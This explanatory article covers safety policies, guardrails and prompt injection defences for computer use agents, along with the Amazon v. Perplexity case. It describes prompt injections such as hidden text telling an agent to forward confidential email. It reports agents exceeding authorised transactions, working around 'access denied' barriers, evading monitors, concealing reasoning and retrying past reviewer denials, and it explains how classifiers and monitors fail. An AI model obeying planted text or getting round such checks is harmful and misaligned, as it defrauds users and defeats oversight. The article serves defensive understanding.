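# Safety policies, guardrails and prompt injection defences for computer use agents

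## What is a computer use agent, and what can go wrong when it acts for someone?

A computer use agent is an AI model that operates a web browser or desktop for a person. It reads the screen, or the text and structure of a web page, and then clicks, types and runs commands until it has finished the task or needs help. Because it uses the same buttons and forms as a person, it can also work in an insurance portal or an old accounting program without the programming interface that older automation mostly depends on.

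Public products of this kind are about two years old. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, opened computer use to outside developers as a beta. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing computer use* (2024), called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Working from screenshots alone, the model completed only 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that tests models on full desktop operating systems. OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, on 23 January 2025, at first only to US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people. On 23 May OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing that model, a version of GPT-4o, with one based on its reasoning model o3.

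AI browsers, which have an agent built in, appeared the same year. They include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). Anthropic instead added an agent to an existing browser with an extension, Claude for Chrome. It moved the extension from research preview to beta alongside the model Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*).

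By 2026 computer use had become a selling point. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, observed that most people still do not work this way. Later that month OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. On 19 November Google let its Gemini assistant for Mac control other apps on the user's computer. Deutscher (2026), in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app*, describes it carrying out tasks of dozens of actions in a background window while the user does something else.

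### One task, step by step

A user might ask an agent to find last month's invoice from a supplier in webmail and pay it on the supplier's site. Besides the user and the model, this task involves a provider (the company that trains the model and sets the rules for its use), a developer (whoever builds the product on top of the model) and a harness (the ordinary software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions). *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, describes this loop of observation and action in detail, and other agents work in much the same way.

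1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with any instructions from the developer and a list of available actions. Anthropic's desktop toolset has 17 of them, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a coordinate and typing text.
2. The model has no view of the webmail yet, so it requests one. The harness takes a screenshot, or reads the page, and returns the result.
3. The model works out the next step from that observation and everything before it, and replies with a structured request, for example a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. Nothing has happened on the computer at this point.
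4. The harness performs the click.
5. The harness adds the outcome, often with a fresh screenshot, to the conversation and calls the model again.

The loop repeats as the agent searches the inbox, opens the message, reads the amount, goes to the supplier's site, fills in the payment form and submits it. It ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

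The model acts on the computer only through the harness, software that the developer controls, which is why so many safety checks sit there. Newer toolsets make those checks harder to place because they let the model request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter. The harness runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure. Because a single reply can now complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve important steps to check before each action.

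An agent can observe a page through screenshots, an accessibility tree or extracted text. A screenshot gives the model pixels, and the model responds with coordinates. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the elements on a page, which screen readers for blind users also rely on. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, each element in that outline has a reference, so the model can click "ref_2" without first finding the link in an image. References keep working when the layout shifts. The harness can also return just the visible text of an article. Embedded video, remote desktop windows and interfaces drawn as images often have no useful entry in the tree, so the model uses screenshots for those. The choice also affects security, because an agent that reads the page's structure can read white text on a white background, which the user can't see.

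### How this differs from a chatbot

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent that presses the wrong button can pay a supplier twice or pay the wrong person. Some of these mistakes are hard to undo, and the agent may have taken ten more steps before anyone checks.

The agent also acts with the user's identity. When a person logs in to webmail, the browser stores proof of who they are. An agent working in the same browser can use that proof, so the site will usually treat its clicks as the user's own. Anthropic warns developers that using the tool in applications with a login increases the risk of bad outcomes from planted instructions. One response is to give the agent its own browser, as Anthropic did for its desktop app in August 2026. In *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, the company promised that nothing from the user's own browser carries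 over unless the user chooses to share it. A separate browser removes most of what an attacker could reach while the agent looks up train times, but it protects the user much less in the invoice task, which cannot start until the agent has access to the mailbox.

In Anthropic's design, the harness returns each observation in a new message with the role "user", the same role that carries the person's request. A label marks the observations as tool output, so they can in principle be distinguished from the request. But the model reads the label as part of the same stream of input, and nothing in the loop forces it to treat the labelled text only as information. A conventional payment script would copy the amount out of the email and ignore the rest, whereas a language model reads the whole email and has learned to follow instructions in text. Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes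 follows commands in page content even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. A chatbot that summarises a web page has the same weakness, but without tools it can usually do no worse than write a misleading summary.

The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* recommends running the agent on an isolated machine with minimal privileges, keeping login details and other sensitive data away from it, limiting it to a list of approved sites, and having a person confirm consequential steps such as payments. The invoice task fits this advice badly. The agent needs a login, and even if the only approved sites were the webmail and the supplier's site, strangers' text would still reach it because anyone can send an email.

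### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied Operator, sorts the risks by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned", and any of the three can make the invoice task go wrong.

The user may be the one with bad intentions. For example, the mailbox might belong to a former business partner whose password the user kept, and the "supplier" might be a company the user set up last week. Each click would look the same as in an honest payment, so the agent has to judge the request from its wording and context. If the model declines, the user may try a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get the model to break its own rules.

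A third party may interfere with an honest request. A prompt injection is text or an image placed in content the agent reads to make it follow someone other than the user. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to meeting requests. One email poses as a vendor's inquiry and contains white text telling the agent to first forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. In the invoice task, the planted text might name a different payee. It could reach the agent through any email it opens, the invoice file or the supplier's site. Prompt injections already appear outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

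These terms are used less consistently than the definitions suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "indirect" prompt injection for instructions in third-party content and "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override developer or system instructions. Direct injection is closer to a jailbreak because the user is the attacker, whereas the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection.

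A forged invoice is harder to classify. The email may contain no instructions to the agent, just a convincing bill with a criminal's account number on it. This is an old kind of fraud that also works on human accountants, and a model that ignored every planted instruction on the web might still pay the bill.

Finally, an agent can do damage even when nobody intends harm. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling ordinary tasks, such as making purchases and managing email, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and the model dates from January 2025,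 but the list gives a good idea of what such mistakes look like. OpenAI also reported that when the model had to copy a long string, such as a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it made mistakes. Bank account numbers are similar strings, so the same problem could affect bank payments.

An agent can also understand the task but go beyond what the user authorised, for example by paying every open invoice from a supplier when the user asked for one. OpenAI tested for this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Without written rules on when to ask the user first, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, had an unauthorized transaction rate of 38.0%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made these tests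 deliberately adversarial, so the rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary payments go wrong. In a separate test, when the agent ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations and without the outside checks that a real product would have.

Keeping these categories separate is more useful than merging them, because a defence against one may do nothing about another. Asking the user to confirm a payment can catch a misread account number and may catch a payee that an attacker inserted, but it won't stop a thief who is using the agent on somebody else's mailbox, since the thief will click "yes". OpenAI has not always drawn the lines in the same place. Its announcement of Operator's model classed attacks by websites as "model mistakes", and there is some reason for this, since an injection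 works only if the model follows it.

### Guardrails and attack success rates

A guardrail is any check, inside or outside the model, that blocks, alters or delays a request or an action under a policy. When Operator launched, its model was trained to refuse many harmful tasks, the surrounding system blocked many gambling sites and drug and gun retailers, and a second model monitored the screen and paused the agent if it detected suspicious content. On email sites, the agent also stopped whenever the user became inactive or left the page, so someone would have had to watch it do the invoice task. Some guardrails influence the model's next step. Anthropic's classifiers scan what the computer use tools return, and when they flag a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user.

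An agent's resistance to attack is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The two rates can differ widely when a scenario allows repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% success rate per attempt therefore becomes about 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100.

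Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too low or too high. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the next attempt, which raises the chance of success. But a 1% average may come from one scenario in a hundred where the attack always works and 99 where it never does, in which case repeating the attack doesn't help. Published rates therefore mean little without the number of attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published estimates of the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In its browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded. It added that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", which seems right for software that people give access to their email and bank accounts.

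## Which user requests may an agent carry out, and who decides?

Several sets of rules from different sources determine whether an agent may pay the supplier's invoice. The law comes first, followed by the provider's usage policy, which sets out what customers may use the models for, and its behaviour specification, which describes how the provider wants the model to respond. The developer's instructions adapt the provider's rules to one product, and the user's request must comply with all these rules. The supplier's website also has terms of use, which are harder to place in this ranking.

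### The order of precedence

OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and a lower level can't override a higher one. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution, has much the same order but treats it as a matter of how far to trust each party, and makes some exceptions. For example, a developer can stop Claude from helping with a task, but Claude should still tell the user that it can't help, so the user can look elsewhere.

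If a developer sells a travel agent built on an OpenAI model and limits it to three airlines' websites, users can't lift that limit by asking. The developer also can't let users place bets through the agent, because OpenAI bans real-money gambling on all its services.

The ranking only governs how the model should behave. Legal duties fall on people and companies, and no instruction from a developer or user can waive them. A request can comply with OpenAI's usage policy and still be illegal where the user lives, and OpenAI warns customers that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

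Websites have no authority in this chain of command. Both companies want their models to treat text on a page as information rather than instructions, which is also the principle behind training models to resist prompt injection. A clause in a site's terms that forbids automated access is therefore not an instruction to the agent, but it is information about what the user may have agreed to when opening an account. OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's guidance on agents contain no general rule that users must follow each website's terms. The closest rule is Anthropic's ban on running multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards.

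### What the providers prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all its products and have no separate chapter on agents. The most relevant clause for agents bans "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Sensitive areas include employment, housing, insurance, medicine, law, and financial activities and credit. An agent could therefore sort 400 job applications by available start date, but a person would have to review the rejections. OpenAI does not define how closely that person must look, so someone who approved 400 rejections in a minute would arguably comply, even though such a review would achieve very little.

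Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and further guidelines for certain products, including agents. When Anthropic added a section on malicious hacking in September 2025, its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) cited the risks of tools such as Claude Code and computer use. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary of a further revision in November 2026, lists review by a qualified person and disclosure of AI use among the high-risk requirements, in areas from credit and housing to physical actions.

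Anthropic is the most specific of the three companies about agents. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what customers may not have an agent do:

- track people's online activities or movements without notification or consent, or compile profiles based on protected attributes
- build websites that imitate legitimate ones, or impersonate people without their consent
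- farm clicks, manipulate polls, spam crisis helplines or file bulk abuse reports
- install monitoring software without authorisation, make fraudulent payments, or use another person's stored login without permission

Many of these were possible before language models, but they required either a script for each site or many people. An agent that can use any website removes much of that work, which is probably why so much of the list concerns doing things in large volumes.

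Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and begins by banning dangerous or illegal activities, which it illustrates with "generating or distributing content" of various kinds. That wording suits a chatbot better than software that fills in forms, although the ban on breaking the law covers both. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also machine-written, adds that high-stakes automated decisions about people's rights need human oversight. All three companies thus make human involvement the main condition for consequential uses.

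### Four possible answers

An agent can carry out a request on its own, ask the user to approve it first, hand a step to the user, or refuse. OpenAI's Operator used all four when it launched in January 2025. It could search a shop and fill a basket without asking. It was supposed to get the user's approval before submitting an order or sending an email. When a site required a password or card details, Operator handed the browser to the user and took no screenshots while the user typed. It refused banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whom to hire.

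Approval and handover protect against different things, although they may look alike to the user, who has to stop and click something in both cases. After an approval, the agent still performs the step and sees whatever is on the screen. In a handover, the user performs the step, so a password typed during it never reaches the model, and the model can't leak it later.

Operator used a blunter form of refusal when it blocked many gambling, drug and gun sites regardless of the user's reason for visiting. A journalist who wanted to compare the warnings on betting sites would have been blocked just as a gambler would. The advantage is that nobody can get past such a block by giving the system a convincing reason.

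OpenAI has since changed both the scope and the strictness of these limits. In July 2025 it published rules for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, that also applied to anyone still using Operator. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions" and not to make automated decisions in areas such as credit, employment and housing without human involvement. The November 2026 policy is broader because it also covers actions and submissions, but it is looser on finance. It lists financial activities among the areas that require human review and has no separate ban on trading. It is unclear from the policy whether the 2025 trading ban extends to newer agents such as dots.

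Responsibility has also shifted towards users. According to ConductAtlas's summary, OpenAI changed its terms on 30 September 2026 to require people who use dots to set appropriate limits, monitor what the agents do, and accept liability for the agents' transactions. Monitoring is a demanding requirement for people who chose an always-on agent so that they wouldn't have to pay attention.

### Dual-use requests, minors and vetted users

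Some requests are dual-use: the same work, such as testing a company's login page for weaknesses, can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's 2025 policy revision banned malicious hacking, but Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the company still supports searching for vulnerabilities if the user has proper consent. A hired tester and an attacker would have the agent take the same steps. The tester has a contract, but the agent usually can't see it, and a user who lies about having a contract can also forge one.

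Providers can check customers in advance so that the agent doesn't have to judge their explanations. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies after reviewing their identity, planned use and safeguards. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. National security and law enforcement customers need OpenAI's review and approval, and must still preserve human judgement in high-stakes decisions, including those about the use of force. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who wants to attack its agents should get permission first.

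Vetting disadvantages people without an institution behind them. A freelance security tester may have a client's full consent and still be unable to get an exception. But if the agent accepted everyone's account of themselves, anyone could get an exception by lying. For ambiguous requests, the better compromise may be for the agent to do the parts that are harmless whether or not the user is telling the truth, such as explaining how to secure a login page, and to reserve probing for vetted accounts.

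The rules for users under 18 are stricter and depend less on intent. OpenAI required ChatGPT agent users to be at least 18. Its 2026 policy also prohibits promoting or facilitating age-restricted goods and services to minors, so an agent should refuse to order alcohol for a 16-year-old even if it would place the same order for an adult. Anthropic has additional guidelines for developers whose products serve minors. However, an age limit on the account gives limited protection with computer use, because a teenager at a parent's unlocked laptop can use the parent's agent, logins and quite possibly saved credit card.

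### Five requests

A user might ask the agent to find and summarise what a conference speaker has posted publicly about battery recycling. None of the prohibitions above covers this, so the agent can go ahead. If the user then asks for a nightly report on where the speaker has been, Anthropic's ban on tracking people's movements without notification or consent applies, even if the report uses only public posts.

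Suppose a user asks an agent to collect the public posts of a thousand people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number at which collection becomes surveillance, so the agent has to judge the request by its purpose. Counting how often the posts mention late buses requires no profile of anyone, and the usage policies would probably allow it. Privacy law may still apply, because public posts can be personal data in the European Union, and the platform's terms may forbid bulk collection. Sorting the thousand people by likely religion to send them targeted messages is more clearly prohibited, because Anthropic bans profiles based on protected attributes and OpenAI bans inferring sensitive attributes. If the user gives no purpose, the agent should ask for one.

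In the third request, a user wants the agent to log in to their father's pension account with a saved password and change his address. Anthropic prohibits the use of another person's stored credentials "without authorization", so the answer depends on whether the father agreed, which the agent can't tell from the screen. A change of address is also a common first step in stealing from an account. Having the user log in keeps the password away from the model but doesn't establish consent. The user's word doesn't establish it either, because a thief would also claim to have permission. A cautious product would refuse, or direct the user to the pension company's procedure for relatives.

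The fourth user wants to sell an index fund and put $20,000 into one company's shares. The money and the account are the user's own, and the trade is legal. Whether the agent may make the trade depends on the provider's rules, which vary by product. OpenAI's 2025 rules for ChatGPT agent forbid it. Under the general policy of November 2026, the trade would need human review, which the user could presumably provide by checking the order before the agent submits it. Anthropic's guidance prohibits "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent financial transactions" and gives brokerage as an example. This seems to target unlicensed or deceptive dealing and leave the decision on an ordinary trade to the developer, who may well block brokers' sites.

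In the last of the five requests, a user asks the agent to buy printer paper on Amazon. The purchase harms nobody, the user has an account, and the usage policies allow it, but Amazon doesn't, at least for agents it hasn't approved. This request is the most innocent of the five, but it is the one that reached a federal appeals court.

### When the website forbids agents

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's logged-in account. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing it of having "persistently refused to operate transparently".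 Amazon sued in November.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. It argued that a customer can't authorise Perplexity to enter Amazon's systems after Amazon has told it to stay out. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes the company as writing that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Amazon had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their logins.

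Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" and presented the case as one about users' freedom to choose their own assistant. Its narrower legal argument was that the only relevant access "was by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

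On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued, on the ground that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

The August decision rests on how Perplexity's assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's account that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. On this account, the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is a tool. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's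 own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

The judges were also wary because the statute is criminal. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they were concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, which counted against Amazon even though its suit was civil.

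Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers are not passive, because they direct the assistant's steps in password-protected parts of the store. The argument has some merit, because the court's distinction depends heavily on the route the data takes, which a shopper would neither notice nor care about. Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's machines, so a similar agent would connect to Amazon directly from the provider's machines and might fare worse in court. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer. This gives companies a legal reason to run agents inside the user's own browser, even though a successful prompt injection there gives an attacker the most access.

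On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, the latest ruling in the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

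The ruling does not give agents a right to shop on Amazon. It concerns a preliminary order and two anti-hacking laws, and the judges left contract and tort claims open. In a footnote, the court preserved "Amazon's ability to regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but thought Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

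*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins; Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that resells a restaurant's meals, but it fits less well when customers use their own accounts and an agent only helps with the clicking.

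A contract claim also brings the user back into the dispute. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, who accepted Amazon's terms. People who used Muse on Amazon that weekend saw a popup stating that access by an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". An agent that encounters this notice during a purchase should stop and show it to the user, whose account is at stake and who can finish the purchase by hand. The agent shouldn't treat the notice as an order or look for a way around it.

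## How do guardrails enforce the policy while the agent works?

In the dishonest version of the invoice task, the agent works in a former business partner's mailbox and the payee is the user's own new company. The providers' rules prohibit this payment. To enforce them while the agent works, a product can have up to six checkpoints between the request and the transfer, each using different information.

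### From the request to the account

The first guardrail is the model's own training. The model has the whole conversation and every page so far, which is more context than most other checks get. It can also refuse at any step, for example when an email reveals that the user shouldn't have access to the mailbox. But a request like "pay my invoice" gives it little reason to refuse. A successful jailbreak or prompt injection also compromises the same model that is supposed to detect it.

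A classifier can screen the request separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a version with two steps. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. This is practical because the probe takes little compute. A separate language model then judges the escalated conversations, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block. But such classifiers cover only a few high-risk subjects, such as hacking and biology, and don't cover a payment from someone else's mailbox.

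Block lists for sites, such as Operator's, are simpler, because software only compares an address with a list. They can't help with the invoice, because the agent has legitimate reasons to use webmail and payment pages. They also fail when developers apply them to only one of the agent's tools instead of every request the browser makes. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) barred an agent this way from navigating directly to the discussion site Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

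A check on each proposed action can stop the payment just before it goes through. The harness holds the click or command while fixed rules or a guard model decide whether to allow it. This check has the best chance of catching the dishonest payment, for instance because the payee is new, but it may miss harm that isn't visible in a single action.

A monitor covers the whole session, so it can recognise a pattern across steps, though by then the agent may already have taken some of them. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, which uses significant compute. Inside the company, a similar system pages staff who can stop the work. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor did. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

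A provider can adjust restrictions for each account based on what it already knows about the user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic offers vetted users Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Neither measure helps much against first-time offenders, because they have no record of misuse.

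### Why a click is hard to check

Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent may check out on Amazon only if the total is under $50. The agent's output, however, might be a click 246 pixels across and 1,023 down. The same click can open an email on one page and delete it on another, so a rule about coordinates would be useless. To apply a rule about purchases, the guardrail must first identify what is under the pointer. Security researchers call this mismatch between rules and raw actions the semantic gap.

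*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that ordinary computers enforce security rules in layers. The operating system can restrict which folders a program writes to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Each layer has the information its own rules need. An agent turns a very general instruction into low-level actions without comparable layers in between. It may also be able to get the same result through a web page, a command line or a programming interface, so a policy has to cover all of them.

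Meng and colleagues use a browser extension to check the requests that the browser sends to a website. Pressing Amazon's order button sends a particular kind of request, however the agent reached the button, and the extension intercepts it. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap" that links its requests to named actions, such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder, so that policies can refer to the names. To enforce the $50 rule, the extension reads the total from the checkout page and compares it with the limit when the agent sends the order.

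A language model chooses the applicable policies from the user's request before the agent reads any web content, and the user confirms the choice. In the researchers' tests, leading models chose correctly more than 94% of the time. The extension increased running time by 7.25% to 15%.

The main difficulty is that someone has to write the sitemaps. The researchers built one by hand for the software site GitLab, covering 51 operations. They expect websites to do this work because websites want to protect their users. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests that some large sites would rather keep agents out, although a sitemap would let them permit browsing and forbid purchases. The method covers only websites, so it can't restrict what an agent does in a desktop accounting program. It also checks whether an action is permitted without tracking what led to it. If the policy permits a payment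 and doesn't restrict the payee, the method allows a payment to a criminal.

In *Secure-CUA* (2026), the agent describes its action in words, such as a click on the link labelled "Categories", so a check can read what the agent meant to click. A separate component finds that link on the screen. It sees the page with the untrusted parts masked, and it doesn't get the task or the agent's reasoning.

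*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing most clicks with "web verbs", which are functions with defined inputs and outputs. Each verb runs through either the website's programming interface or a maintained script that operates its pages, and can carry policy tags, conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and a log. This would give a guardrail the most information to check, but part of the appeal of computer use is that it needs no such preparation.

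### Asking a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's version, auto mode, began in its coding tool Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for most subscribers in August, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps.

Fixed rules run first, so an organisation can always forbid certain actions or require a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't check harmless operations, such as reading files, or edits inside the user's project. The classifier checks other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

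The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, since planted instructions arrive there. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the attempt, which the user never requested, but not the file. Without this text, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

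The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. Anthropic published these error rates for Claude Code:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
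| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

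In later tests, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic slipped into a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers themselves caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases designed to make it fail. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

All these numbers come from coding, where the semantic gap is narrower because a command to delete a branch, for example, usually names the branch. Auto mode also covers actions in the browser, but a classifier that received only a click's coordinate, without the page, would have little information for judging the action. The error rates for code are therefore weak evidence of how well such a check would catch a wrong payment on a supplier's website.

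OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature of the same name, in which a second agent reviews requests to cross those limits, including requests by the browser tool to open a new website. Permission prompts for controlling a desktop app still go to the user.

OpenAI gives its reviewer much of the information that Anthropic withholds from its own. The reviewer receives a compact transcript with the agent's updates and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

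*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It denied 99.3% of actions prompted by injections designed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included deletions and data tampering, partly because the reviewer classed some of those cases as too minor to block. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers managed to mislead the reviewer and that they don't expect this kind of system to give guarantees.

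Auto-review also depends on which actions the developer chooses to have reviewed. If opening the supplier's site needs review but clicks on the site don't, the reviewer may approve the visit and never check the payment.

### What agents do after a denial

When either product denies an action, it gives the agent a reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, auto mode hands the decision to a person and Auto-review interrupts the agent. Both also limit total denials. These limits matter because the reviewer could make a mistake on each new attempt. If a reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. In practice, the reviewer will often give the same answer to an identical command, but an agent that keeps rewording its request is more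 likely to get it approved.

OpenAI tested whether its models comply with these denials by starting each run just after Auto-review had rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup, which OpenAI had configured poorly for the test. Astra made no such attempts. OpenAI created the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra was not trained on it.

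Both models did much worse with the "access denied" errors and similar warnings mentioned earlier (64% for Sol and 19% for Astra). The wording may explain part of the gap. Auto-review's message says that the action was unsafe and rules out similar ones, whereas an agent that gets an error message has to work out whether the action is prohibited or something has broken. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the wording made a difference. Still, developers can write clearer denials with almost no effort.

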